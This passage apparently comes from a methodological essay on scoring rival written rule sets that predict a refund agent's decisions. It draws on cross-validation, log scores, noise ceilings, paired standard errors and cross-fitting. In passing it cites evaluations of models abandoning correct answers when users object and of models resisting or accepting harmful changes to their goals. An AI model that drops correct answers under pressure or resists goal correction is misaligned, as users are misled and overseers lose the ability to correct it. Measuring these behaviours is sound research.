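Psychologists have a formal version of the more demanding tests. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, set out a procedure that they trace to a 1951 proposal by Charles Mosier. Ordinary cross-validation divides data from one experimental design at random. With a large sample, the two parts are almost identical, so an overly flexible model that wins on one will nearly always win on the other. The generalization criterion instead tests models on conditions that differ from those used to fit them:

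1. Divide the experimental conditions into a calibration design and a generalization design, choosing the second so that the rivals predict different behavior there.
2. Estimate each model's parameters from the calibration data.
3. Check that the estimates are precise, and change the division if they are not.
4. Keep the estimates fixed and compute each model's predictions for the generalization design. If the predictions barely differ, change the division.
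5. Measure the discrepancy between each model's predictions and the behavior observed.
6. Select the model with the smallest discrepancy.

For two models a and b, the comparison is

g = D[Qₐ(X₂, θ̂ₐ), S₂] − D[Q_b(X₂, θ̂_b), S₂],

where X₂ is the generalization design, θ̂ stands for the parameter estimates from calibration, Q for a model's predictions, S₂ for the behavior observed and D for the discrepancy. A positive g favors model b.

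Busemeyer and Wang illustrate the difference with simulated choices between two risky actions, so they know the true process that generated the choices. In that process, people find it harder to tell which action is better when the payoffs vary widely. One candidate model included this principle but wrongly assumed that people value money in direct proportion to its amount. A second lacked the principle but had six adjustable parameters, and a third lacked it and had only one.

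The researchers fitted all three models to 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs. On a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters, the six-parameter model scored best, at 44.8, against 176.8 for the model with the right principle and 840.8 for the simplest. They then used the fitted models to predict choices in 12 conditions with large payoffs. The six-parameter model's misfit was 74,216, compared with 6,420 for the simplest model and 272 for the model with the right principle. The penalty for extra parameters was too small to prevent the wrong choice of model, because with 2,000 simulated choices per condition the gain in fit was much larger.

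In a rule set, the wording takes the place of fitted parameters. The author might write rules from requests about cheap kitchen goods, freeze the text, and use it to predict decisions about expensive furniture. Busemeyer and Wang's method assumes that parameters keep their values in the new design, so the words in a rule set must keep their meanings. If "defect" needs a new definition before anyone can apply it to another domain, such as flights, that definition is in effect an added parameter. Busemeyer and Wang also accept a weaker test that gives each rival the same number of new parameters. A test of rule sets could therefore allow each one an extra definition, written before seeing any decisions about flights.

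### Predicting decisions that a language model has not yet shown

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied several of these tests to AI. Their theory is that a model acts as if it held a single degree of belief about each case, and becomes more likely to act as that belief rises. They tested it on nine language models in three domains. The models judged whether patients should be screened for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average.

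Each domain had 500 cases, and for each case the researchers collected 16 answers: three about how likely something was and 13 decisions. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formal theory is

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z),

where z is the inferred belief, logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and βⱼ is positive. They fitted the theory on about 64% of cases, used 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and tested on the remaining 20%. For each test case, they inferred the belief from the likelihood answers and predicted the decisions, and then did the reverse.

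For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was much lower for less capable models.

Smolin and Wilder then held out whole types of decision. They had framed equivalent choices in three ways. For kidney disease, they might tell a model to screen anyone with at least a 33.3% chance of having it, or that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Or they might offer a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one if not. Someone who maximizes expected value would treat all three alike. The researchers fitted the theory to two framings and predicted the third, did the same with three domains, and finally changed framing and domain together. For the most capable models, predictions stayed accurate in all three tests, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in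 decisions. For weaker models, accuracy fell well below its level in the original test. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent screening decision, so a rule based on their screening decisions would mispredict their bets.

These results support the theory across phrasings, stakes and domains, at least for one-off decisions about an uncertain fact. But the predictor saw some of the model's answers about a patient before predicting the others. A reader of a rule set normally lacks that advantage. Someone applying rule set A, for example, sees only the customer's request. The researchers also dropped any case in which a model gave even one answer their program could not parse. For Llama 3.1 70B, this left only 63% of the Werewolf cases, and its results may not hold for the rest.

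### Profiles of people under changed rules

In the second study, *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked which descriptions of people help a language model simulate human behavior when the rules of a game change. One language model wrote profiles from records of earlier games, scoring each player on features such as "withdrawal after adverse peer behavior". Another read the profiles and played new games. The study is relevant here because the researchers chose what a verbal description should contain under one set of rules and tested that choice under another.

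In the public-goods games, players decided how much to put into a shared pot. In the bargaining games, they traded chips without knowing what the chips were worth to other players. In the money-request games, two players each asked for a sum and could earn a bonus that depended on both requests. The researchers picked the features that most improved the simulations in the learning data, then tested them on different people playing under new designs. On their scale, a score of 0 means the simulations did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means they came about as close as a second sample of people would.

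| Game | Rules for learning | Rules for testing | Best single feature | All features | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 366 game designs | 40 new designs | 65.5 | 62.5 | −1.0 |
| Bargaining | Two or three types of chip | Four types of chip | 77.5 | 53.1 | 40.5 |
| Money request | 596 payoff designs | 884 new designs | 73.5 | 70.8 | 12.2 |

In every game, using a single well-chosen feature worked better than using no profile. Na and colleagues had also found a second feature for each game that reduced error further in the learning data, but adding it brought no clear benefit under the new rules. Selecting features on limited data would produce this result, although the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as the two features giving the simulator conflicting guidance.

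The profiles transferred less well between different games. When the simulator played the public-goods games with profiles from the money-request games, the score fell to −68.0, far worse than with no profile. A rule set written for refunds could likewise be worse than no rules for predicting how the agent handles complaints about staff.

The high money-request score also depends on the researchers' decision to pool requests from all designs that shared a bonus rule. When they scored each payoff design separately, simulations without a profile did better than those with one. The profiles had made the predicted overall mix of requests more accurate without improving predictions of which payoffs led to which request. A rule set for the refund agent could fail in the same way. It could predict the right share of refunds under a new policy but be wrong about which customers get them, so the owner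 should score the prediction for each refund request separately.

### How a test leaks

Even a well-planned test gives misleading results if information about the final set influences the rules. Near-duplicates can easily cause this. A customer might send three messages about one cracked kettle, and a random split could put two in the writing set and one in the final set. A rule that fits only that customer would then be credited with predicting a new case. The owner should split by customer or by type of complaint, and keep related messages together. Na and colleagues did this in the bargaining study, where all three players in a group, and both games they played, stayed on the same side of every split. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used a stricter split, with 500 test tasks that shared no topic with anything the optimizer had seen. The optimized prompt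 raised the score on those tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 validation tasks.

The author may also have seen the test cases. An employee who has handled refunds all month will write rules that suit that month's requests, even if the owner shows them only the writing set. Similarly, a language model may have been trained on a public dataset. Na and colleagues reduced this risk by using models with reported knowledge cutoffs in 2024 and experiments first posted in August and September 2025. Searching the rules for copied text also helps, although this misses paraphrases. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* searched 19 prompts for eight-word sequences from benchmark examples and found none in 16 of them.

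The simplest protection against an author who knows too much is to test on requests that arrive after the rules are finished. But the company that supplies the target model may update it while those requests come in. If it does so on Wednesday, good rules written from Monday's log could fail only because the agent has changed. Where the supplier offers a dated version of the model, the owner should use it throughout, as Na and colleagues did with their simulator. The owner should also freeze the shop's own instructions to the agent, and run the same 50 or so requests before and after the study. If the agent's decisions differ more between those two runs than between repeated runs on a single day, the target has probably changed.

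### The dispute over cross-validation

Psychologists disagree about how much held-out prediction can establish, and about whether new kinds of cases deserve extra weight. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, criticize a method that fits a model to all observations but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for every observation. Take the law "the agent grants every request that reports a defect", and a rival that says it grants some unknown fraction of them. Suppose that n such requests arrive and the agent grants them all. The law gives each grant a probability of 1. The rival, if it starts with every fraction equally likely and learns from the other n − 1 grants, gives each one a probability of n/(n + 1). The law's total advantage in log probability is

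−n log(n/(n + 1)),

which approaches 1 as n grows. Converted into a weight between the two theories, that is e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. Even a million grants without an exception would leave the law at 73%, because the same data teach the rival to imitate it.

Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, doubts that such simplified examples reveal much about real research, and responds with one in which a different method, the Bayes factor, gives a poor result. The Bayes factor compares how probable the data were under each of two models before either was fitted to any data. If a law has a single exception in an endless run of successes, the Bayes factor rejects it with certainty, though most scientists would keep a law that was so nearly right.

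Navarro's larger objection is that statistical methods usually measure how well a model predicts more data from the same process, whereas scientists want theories that hold in systematically different situations. In one of Navarro's own projects, a statistical procedure found the simplest adequate account of how similar people judged nine colored shapes to be. Navarro and a colleague used that account to predict how people sorted the same shapes into categories, and it did badly. People could sort by a single feature, such as whether a shape was a circle, but the account did not represent such features separately. Navarro doubts that any purely statistical procedure could have solved that problem.

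In *What factors are most important in finding the best model*, Evans (2020) replies that researchers should judge a theory on all the data. He agrees that novel predictions help researchers find informative experiments, but argues that the results then count the same as any other observations of the process. A theory that predicts a surprising new effect but does much worse than its rivals on everything already known is not the best explanation. Evans also objects to Navarro's separation of a theory's core from its ancillary assumptions, the details that somebody must add to make it testable. He argues that if researchers can blame every failure on those details, the theory can fit anything. For example, someone could defend rule set A by blaming each wrong prediction on the reader's definition of "defect". Evans would treat A combined with each definition as a separate theory and compare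 them all.

Evans's case for using all the data is harder to apply to verbal theories, because the quantitative methods he recommends correct for a model's flexibility, and an English sentence has no parameters to count. Requests that shaped a theory's wording should therefore carry little weight, whether ordinary or unusual. Among the rest, Evans is right that unusual requests deserve no automatic extra weight. The owner can report accuracy separately for familiar and new kinds of request, then weigh the two results by the decision at hand. If the shop is about to start selling flights, a few hundred test requests about canceled flights matter more than another thousand about kettles.

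## Scoring rival rule sets fairly

The simplest score for a rule set is its accuracy across all the requests the owner tests on, whatever their mix. But accuracy can mislead. If the agent grants 80% of requests, a reader who always predicts a grant is right 80% of the time without having learned anything about defects or photos. Accuracy also treats a hesitant guess the same as a near-certain forecast, although an owner who relies on a forecast needs to know how much to trust it.

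### The log score

The log score takes confidence into account. For each request, the owner takes the logarithm of the probability pᵢ that the theory gave to what the agent did, then averages over all n requests:

log score = (1/n) Σ ln pᵢ.

The score is never above zero, and higher is better. Researchers often drop the minus sign and report a loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

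Suppose two theories each predict 80% of decisions correctly. One always gives its prediction a probability of 0.80, and the other always gives 0.99. Their losses per request are

−(0.8 ln 0.80 + 0.2 ln 0.20) ≈ 0.50 and −(0.8 ln 0.99 + 0.2 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.93.

A coin toss, which gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, has an average log loss of 0.69 nats. The overconfident theory does worse, even though it is right four times in five, because each error adds 4.6 nats to its total loss.

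The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a theory gets its best expected score by giving the true probability. The Brier score is also proper. It is the squared difference between the probability of a grant and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of it to train language models to state their confidence. The two theories lose 0.16 and 0.20 on the Brier score, a much smaller gap than on the log score. The log score suits an owner for whom a confident mistake would be especially harmful. However, a theory's log loss becomes infinite if even one event occurs that it gave a probability of zero, so the owner should set limits on the probabilities before the test, such as 0.01 and 0.99, and apply them to every rival.

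### Getting probabilities from words

Rule set A predicts a grant or a denial but gives no probability. One way to get one is to collect repeated readings. If seven of ten readings of A predict a grant for the toaster that smells of burning, a grant gets a probability of 0.7. This share measures how ambiguous the words are, not how often the theory is wrong. Rule set B is clear about requests without a photo, so all ten readings predict a denial, and a grant gets a probability of zero however often the agent grants such requests. One model's readings can also be too uniform. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests to name one travel destination produced only two different answers, while a single request for a list with probabilities produced 35.

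The owner can instead ask the reader to state a probability. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models' predictions with human responses, reports that most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated it outright than when researchers sampled them repeatedly. Models trained on behavioral data tended to come closer when sampled. But research reviewed in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) has found that stated confidence is often too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that prompting alone does not consistently fix this, and that the numbers depend on how the prompt is worded. Rule sets that contain words such as "usually" are also hard to turn into probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models rank such words much as people do but attach poorly calibrated probabilities to them, and that a model that gives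 the same number every time is not necessarily more accurate.

With a fitted error rate, like the ε in the slot-machine example, the reader doesn't have to state a confidence. If A gets 60 of the 300 selection requests wrong, the owner gives each of its predictions a probability of 0.80 in the final test. This corrects overconfidence on average, but it gives the cracked kettle and the doubtful toaster the same probability.

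Combining repeated readings with a fitted rate works better than either alone. The owner collects ten readings of each selection request and checks how often the agent granted the refund at each level of agreement among the readings. If the agent granted 65% of the requests for which nine or ten readings predicted a grant, the owner uses 0.65 as the probability for such requests in the final test. The owner does this for every rival rule set and fixes the probabilities before opening the final set.

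### The noise ceiling

Some of a theory's errors may come from randomness in the target model. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the refund agent may grant a request on one run and deny it on the next. The noise ceiling is the best score any theory could reach given this variation.

Suppose the agent follows rule set A 80% of the time and does the opposite, at random, the other 20%. Even someone who knows this can do no better than predict what A implies every time, and will be right 80% of the time. The lowest possible loss is 0.50 nats, which the theory with 0.80 confidence achieved, so no theory could predict this agent better. If the agent instead always gave the same answer to a repeated request, the highest possible accuracy would be 100%, and a theory with 80% accuracy would have missed something about the fifth of requests it got wrong.

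To find out which is true, the owner sends each request through the agent many times, starting a new conversation each time. If qᵢ is the probability that the agent grants request i, the ceilings are

best accuracy = average of max(qᵢ, 1 − qᵢ)

best log score = average of qᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − qᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ).

Using the observed share of grants for qᵢ makes the ceiling too high when there are few repeats. An agent that tosses a coin has a true ceiling of 50%, but the more common answer in ten runs makes up 62% of them on average. The owner can avoid this by finding the more common answer in five runs and counting how often the other five match it, though this gives a slightly low estimate. Using the agent's agreement with itself as the ceiling can also make it too low. An agent that follows a rule 80% of the time has a ceiling of 80%, but it gives the same answer twice on only 68% of requests (0.8²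 + 0.2²).

Repeating only a subset of requests saves money. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a study that ran 200 test prompts through each model a second time with a new random seed, then resampled the results 10,000 times to measure how uncertain the noise estimate was.

The owner should test the agent at the temperature the shop uses. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering it to remove noise, because that changes the behavior under study. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly across questions between one third and one. Its average score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

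### Baselines a rule set must beat

A score can be close to the ceiling even when the rule set contributes nothing to it. In *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026), ten language models each wrote a description of themselves. Other models read the descriptions as instructions and made 110 choices between pairs of options. The researchers then compared these choices with those of the model that wrote the description, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns of choice. The average was 0.875 with 500-word descriptions, but the same readers scored 0.892 with no description and 0.883 after reading unrelated prose. A fresh copy of the model that wrote the description scored 0.979, so there was room to do better.

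The readers could use a description. When the researchers gave models explicit preferences in a policy of about 150 words, those models' self-descriptions raised other models' scores by 0.185, nearly as much as the policy text did (0.198). So the ordinary self-descriptions apparently lacked the information the readers needed.

Any rule set should therefore at least beat the no-theory baseline. If the reader predicts 70% of refund decisions without rules and 74% with them, and the noise ceiling is 80%, the rules add 4 of the 10 percentage points available. Normalized Simulatability Gain, a measure of how much explanations help a reader, also compares predictions made with and without the explanations. The owner should also include, as a baseline, a predictor that always gives the more common decision.

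When a task has correct answers, a reader can predict a competent model simply by solving the task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the agreement to expect between two independent respondents with accuracies m and p on a right-or-wrong measure:

expected agreement = mp + (1 − m)(1 − p).

If the reader and the target model are each right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors are independent. For the refund agent, the correct answer is the decision the shop's written policy requires. An agent that follows the policy 90% of the time is 90% predictable from the policy alone, so to do better, a rule set has to predict some of the departures.

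A shuffled rule set tests whether the content of the rules matters. The owner keeps the wording and length but swaps the conditions, so that the rule for photos now applies to late complaints and vice versa. This control is useful because any text can change what a reader does. In the experiment by Babu and colleagues, 529 words about ocean currents lowered a model's similarity to its own earlier choices from 0.979 to 0.954.

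Raw examples are a tougher rival to the rule set. The owner gives the reader logged requests with the agent's decisions, in about as many words as the rule set, and no rules. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measure a description's value as the number of extra examples a predictor would need to reach the same expected error without it. They calculated this for an ideal predictor in a numerical task with five unknown weights. A very specific description that was certain to concern the right task was worth about 106 examples. If there was a one-in-ten chance that it concerned a different task, it was worth fewer than five, and making it more specific barely helped, because nothing in the prompt showed whether it applied. Once the predictor had seen 100 examples and could check the description against them, the description was worth another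 83.5. A real rule set may be wrong in more complicated ways, but the result is a good reason to test rules and examples together as well as separately. Nguyen and colleagues also found that language models underused very specific descriptions when they answered without reasoning first, so the reader should have reasoning turned on.

The examples need a fair format. Babu and colleagues at first listed the chosen option before the rejected one in every example. Readers picked up the pattern and chose the first option in new questions 63% of the time, up from about 50%, which lowered their scores. This would have made it too easy for a rule set to outperform the examples. Most of the loss disappeared after the researchers randomized the order and used more stable questions as examples, but readers given 50 to 57 real choices still did not score detectably higher than readers given none.

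### Rules written for a different model

A rule set can beat all these baselines even if it only describes AI models in general. The owner can check for this by giving the reader a rule set written for another shop's agent. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) devised an early test of this kind in *Report Cards*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read samples of nine models' answers on a topic and wrote a card summarizing each model's strengths and weaknesses. A guesser, Llama 3.1 405B, then saw two models' answers to a three-question quiz, along with both models' cards, and had to match each card to the right model's answers. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

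The researchers ran 8,640 trials per topic. They compared the cards with raw examples from each model, usually four, and with a constant predictor that always attributed the better quiz to the model that was stronger on the topic overall. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for five of the ten topics.

| Topic | Cards | Raw examples | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75 | 71 | 72 |
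| High school physics | 73 | 59 | 70 |
| High school biology | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Willingness to accept harmful changes to its goals | 74 | 90 | 56 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 80 | 95 | 60 |

On academic subjects, the cards never beat the constant predictor by more than three points, so knowing which model was stronger accounted for most of their success. On the two AI-risk topics, they beat it by 18 and 20 points, but raw examples did even better. Yang and colleagues attribute part of that lead to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", which identify a model by its style. When they kept only the final choice from each answer, the cards did better than the examples. The result also depended heavily on the guesser. In a separate comparison on four subjects, Llama 3 8B matched only 43% to 49% of the cards correctly, while Llama 3.1 405B matched 70% to 84%.

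The guesser in this test has already seen the answers, so a card only has to fit one model better than the other. A rule set could therefore pass without predicting any decisions. Later studies made the test harder by swapping descriptions in a prediction task.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured twelve models on nine evaluations, one of which recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They showed each model the exact test questions and asked it to estimate its own rates. A model's estimates correlated with its behavior at 0.24 on average. Other models' estimates of their own rates correlated with that behavior at 0.35, and the other models' average measured behavior correlated with it at 0.53. The self-estimates seem to have come from general knowledge of AI assistants.

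Descriptions of people can pass the same check. In *Before You Say It* (2026), a language model predicted what people would say from patterns in their earlier conversations. Its predictions scored 0.597 with a person's own patterns, 0.460 with another participant's and 0.463 with none. If another agent's rules predict the refund agent's behavior as well as rule set A does, A may still be useful for forecasting, but it gives the owner no reason to think this agent differs from others.

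### Penalizing complexity in text

Formal model comparison often scores theories on the same data used to fit them and subtracts something for flexibility. The two best-known formulas are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability the fitted model gives to the data. Lower values are better. With 500 observations, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 points under AIC and 6.2 under BIC.

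Gronau and Wagenmakers note that both criteria assume the number of free parameters approximates a model's complexity. This assumption fails for rule sets. Rule set A with a fitted error rate has one free parameter, and it would still have one if its author added forty exceptions for lamps, Sundays and so on. Counting rules instead does not help, because an author can join ten rules with "or" and call them one.

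Word limits are the easiest substitute. Yang and colleagues capped their cards at 768 words and twelve criteria. A cap keeps rule sets readable and stops authors from copying out the log, but length is a poor measure of content. The self-descriptions in *The Quine Test* transferred no better at 2,000 words than at 100.

Description length is a more principled penalty. It adds the number of bits needed to write down the theory to the number needed to record the data with the theory's help, and the theory with the smallest total is the best. Suppose each word takes 10 bits and the theory gives its predictions a probability of 0.80. Recording an outcome then takes 2.3 bits if the prediction was wrong and 0.3 if it was right, so a twelve-word exception has to correct the predictions for 60 requests to offset the 120 bits it adds. That would eliminate the exception for lamps. However, the number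 of bits per word depends on the code. If the code is based on a language model's probabilities, familiar phrases take fewer bits, so a rule set is penalized less if it sounds plausible. Rule set C would do very well, since "fair" adds only one word and the total leaves out the knowledge of fairness that the reader supplies.

Scoring rule sets on held-out requests requires no separate measure of complexity, because overfitted exceptions don't improve predictions on new requests. There is some evidence that held-out scoring is enough to identify the right model. *Comparing Model Comparison Methods* (Schultheis, Singhaniya and Chaplot, 2013) simulated data from three formulas for how memory fades and tested which methods identified the formula behind each dataset. A simple form of cross-validation identified the right formula in over 90% of cases on average, while AIC and raw goodness of fit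 did worst overall. The formulas had at most two parameters, so the result supports held-out scoring for rule sets only indirectly.

Held-out scores do not penalize exceptions that never apply to a test request, so a rule set padded with them can tie with a shorter one. The owner should set the same word limit for all rival rule sets in advance, rank them by held-out log score, and prefer the shorter text when the scores are too close to tell apart.

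### Comparing two rule sets case by case

Whether two scores are too close depends on the uncertainty in their difference. Because both rule sets face the same requests, the owner can subtract one score from the other on each request. For request i, let dᵢ = ln pᵢ(A) − ln pᵢ(B), and let d̄ be the average. Miller gives the standard error for such paired differences:

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ].

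Suppose A and B make the same prediction on 420 of 500 requests and differ on 80, of which A gets 50 right and B gets 30. Each assigns a probability of 0.80 to its predictions. The difference dᵢ is zero where they agree and ±1.39 where they differ, so A leads by an average of 0.055 nats with a standard error of 0.025. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is 0.007 to 0.104. If A is right on 80% of all requests and B on 76%, treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.036 and an interval that includes zero. The paired comparison has a smaller standard error because requests that both rule sets get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise. *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports log-score differences between models of human judgment with a standard error on each difference.

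Running each request through the agent several times reduces the uncertainty further, and the same runs can be used to estimate the noise ceiling. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for two language models tested on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. Without pairing or repeats, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 percentage points. Either pairing or averaging over repeats reduces it to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The owner must average the repeats for each request before applying the formula, because four runs of 500 requests are not 2,000 independent observations.

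Requests that share a template are not independent either. Suppose the 500 requests come from 50 templates, each with ten variants that change only the product. If A handles a cracked kettle better than B does, it will probably handle a cracked teapot better too, so the second request adds little evidence. Miller's formula for clustered data adds up the deviations within each template before squaring them:

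SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ],

where d_ic is the difference on request i from template c. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. In the refund example, if all ten variants of a template always gave the same result, the standard error would rise from 0.025 to about 0.078, and A's lead of 0.055 would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

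With three or more rule sets, the owner can fit one mixed-effects model with a separate offset for each template. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this accounts for the same correlation as Miller's clustered formula when requests are equally similar within every template. When some templates have near-identical variants and others do not, the mixed model only approximates the uncertainty, and Miller's formula is the safer check. Neither method can make up for too few templates, so the owner would learn more from 50 new templates than from ten more variants of each existing one.

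## When rival rule sets make the same predictions

More templates help the owner choose between rule sets A and B only if A and B predict different decisions on those templates. If defects and photos always appeared together, the owner could not tell A from B, no matter how many requests they tested.

Two rule sets can have equal scores but make different predictions. If each is right on 80% of requests but they are wrong on different ones, they disagree on 40% of requests. The two PRISM constitutions with nearly equal scores, for instance, had very different contents. An owner who finds two close scores should check how often the predictions differ before interpreting the tie.

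### Mimicry and flexibility

Mimicry is the ability of one theory to fit behavior produced by another. Flexibility is the range of behavior that a theory can fit, whatever produced it. Ten requests, each granted or denied, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Rule set C is vague enough to fit any of them, while A and B each fit exactly one. If the customers who report a defect are the same ones who attach a photo, A and B fit the same pattern, so they mimic each other perfectly even though neither is flexible.

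A flexible theory can usually mimic its rivals to some extent, because it can fit most of the data they produce. If they cannot mimic it in turn, a comparison based on fit alone favors the flexible theory even when it is wrong. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, illustrate this with two memory-decay formulas for the probability of recalling something after a time t. The first is (1 + t)⁻ᵃ, and the second is (b + t)⁻ᵃ, where b can be anything from 1 to 2. Setting b to 1 turns the second formula into the first, so with thorough fitting the second always fits at least as well, even on data that the first generated.

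### The cross-fitting method

Wagenmakers and three colleagues introduced a way to measure mimicry, the parametric bootstrap cross-fitting method, in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004). For two models, X and Y, it works as follows:

1. Resample. Draw observations at random from the real data, putting each one back, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Fit. Estimate the parameters of both models from this sample.
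3. Simulate. Generate one artificial data set from the fitted X and another from the fitted Y.
4. Refit. Fit both models to each artificial data set.
5. Subtract. For each artificial data set, calculate Δ, the fit of X minus the fit of Y.
6. Repeat the whole sequence many times, for example 1,000.

The result is two distributions of Δ, one for data that X generated and one for data that Y generated. The researcher then calculates Δ for the real data and selects the model under which that value is more likely.

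If the two distributions do not overlap, neither model mimics the other. If they do overlap, the researcher can estimate the risk of selecting the wrong model. Distributions that lie unevenly around zero indicate that one model is more flexible. Suppose Y typically fits 5 points better than X on data generated by Y, and 1 point better on data generated by X. A 1-point lead for Y on the real data is then evidence for X.

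Schultheis and Naidu compared this procedure with a simpler one that skips the first two steps and draws parameter values at random from preset ranges. They simulated data from three memory formulas in 54 situations that differed in noise, amount of data and thoroughness of fitting. The original version rarely did better than picking the model with the best fit, and often did worse. The simpler version consistently did better, but the researchers drew its parameters from the same distribution they had used to generate the test data. That gave it an advantage it wouldn't have with real behavior, where the distribution is unknown.

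The method also works for three or more models. The researcher records how well every model fits each artificial data set, finds the ten artificial data sets whose results are most similar to those for the real data, and picks the model that generated most of them. In simulations by Schultheis and Naidu, this simple classifier beat a decision tree and a neural network. In *Decision Criteria for Model Comparison Using the Parametric Bootstrap Cross-Fitting Method*, Schultheis and Singhaniya (2015) compared eight ways of making the final choice and recommended this classifier for two models as well.

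### A lead that shrank

In 2011, psychologists used cross-fitting to compare two theories of recognition memory. Participants studied lists of words and later rated how sure they were that a word had been on the list. Both theories assume that studied words tend to feel more familiar than new ones. The unequal-variance theory adds that studied words vary more in strength than new words. The dual-process theory adds that people sometimes recollect a word outright and otherwise rely on familiarity.

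The researchers compared the two theories separately for each of the 97 people in seven data sets. The unequal-variance theory fit better in 65% of the comparisons. It was also generally the more flexible theory, and after the researchers adjusted for this, it did better in 56%.

The theories were harder to tell apart when the researchers analyzed each participant separately. When they summed the differences in fit across all participants in a typical data set, the distributions simulated from the two theories did not overlap, so the theories looked easy to tell apart. For single participants, the distributions always overlapped. For one representative person, the wrong theory fitted better in 10% of simulations from one theory and 14% of those from the other.

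The 56% share makes the two theories look more evenly matched than they were. The unequal-variance theory won twice as often as the dual-process theory among people whose data carried less than a 15% risk of selecting the wrong theory, while the dual-process theory won four times as often among people with a risk above 35%. When the data cannot separate two theories, the method tends to select the less flexible one, which here is the dual-process theory, so many of that theory's wins came from people whose answers provided little evidence for either.

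### From parameters to words

A finished rule set has no parameters to refit except its error rate, so the owner can check for mimicry by counting how often two rule sets predict different decisions. This can be done before running the agent. But if the reader applies the same rules inconsistently, that can look like disagreement between the rule sets. If two readings of A give different predictions for 5% of requests, a 3% difference between A and B may come only from this inconsistency. For each request, the owner should therefore compare the most common prediction from about ten readings of A with the most common from about ten readings of B.

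Suppose A and B disagree on 6 of 200 logged requests, and the agent follows A 80% of the time. On the other 194 requests, A and B are right or wrong together, so the whole comparison rests on six decisions. A will be right on 4.8 of them on average and B on 1.2, a difference of only 1.8 percentage points over the full log. B ties or beats A whenever the agent departs from A on at least three of the six:

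P = Σ (k = 3 to 6) C(6, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁶⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.10.

So about one time in ten, the owner would see a tie (8.2%) or a win for the wrong rule set (1.7%). The probability of either result falls to about 0.3% with 20 disagreements and about one in five million with 60. The owner would need roughly 2,000 ordinary requests to collect 60 disagreements at this rate. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent.

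A procedure that writes rules from data does have something to refit, namely the rules. Imagine two AI rule writers, one that may refer only to what customers say and one that may refer only to what they attach. Each writes rules for the real log. A program then generates artificial decisions from each set of rules, with some random errors, and both writers write new rules for both sets of decisions. The owner scores the new rules on artificial decisions that the writers did not see. If the attachment writer can predict decisions generated by a rule about defects almost as well as the other writer can, its success with the real agent is weak evidence that the agent responds to photos. (With many repeats, such scores can fill a confusion matrix.)

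Automated discovery has already produced different theories that make similar predictions. Prystawski and colleagues had AI agents develop models of how people judge which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. Three independent runs, each with new human participants, ended with four leading models. Three assume that people compare a sequence with a mental prototype, and the fourth assumes that they weigh whether a fair coin or a more regular process produced it. Yet any two models' predicted probabilities typically differed by no more than 0.092.

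Small differences in fit can still be detected with enough choices. On the pooled data of about 11,000 choices, the best prototype model beat the fourth model by 102 nats in total, with a standard error of 17. That is less than 0.01 nats per choice, so a study of a few hundred choices would probably have missed it.

### Finding and building discriminating cases

A discriminating case is a test case on which rival rule sets predict different behavior. The owner can find such cases in old logs by having the reader apply both rule sets to every request and keeping the requests where the predictions differ. This search doesn't use the agent's decisions, so the cases remain a fair test as long as nobody used them to write or choose the rules.

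If the log contains too few cases where the rule sets make different predictions, the owner can build some, for example by removing the photo from a complaint about a cracked kettle or adding one to a request from a customer who changed their mind. Vision researchers build test images on the same principle. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes a method in which a program adjusts an image until two neural networks classify it differently, and people then say what they see. Because the networks disagree, any answer counts against at least one of them.

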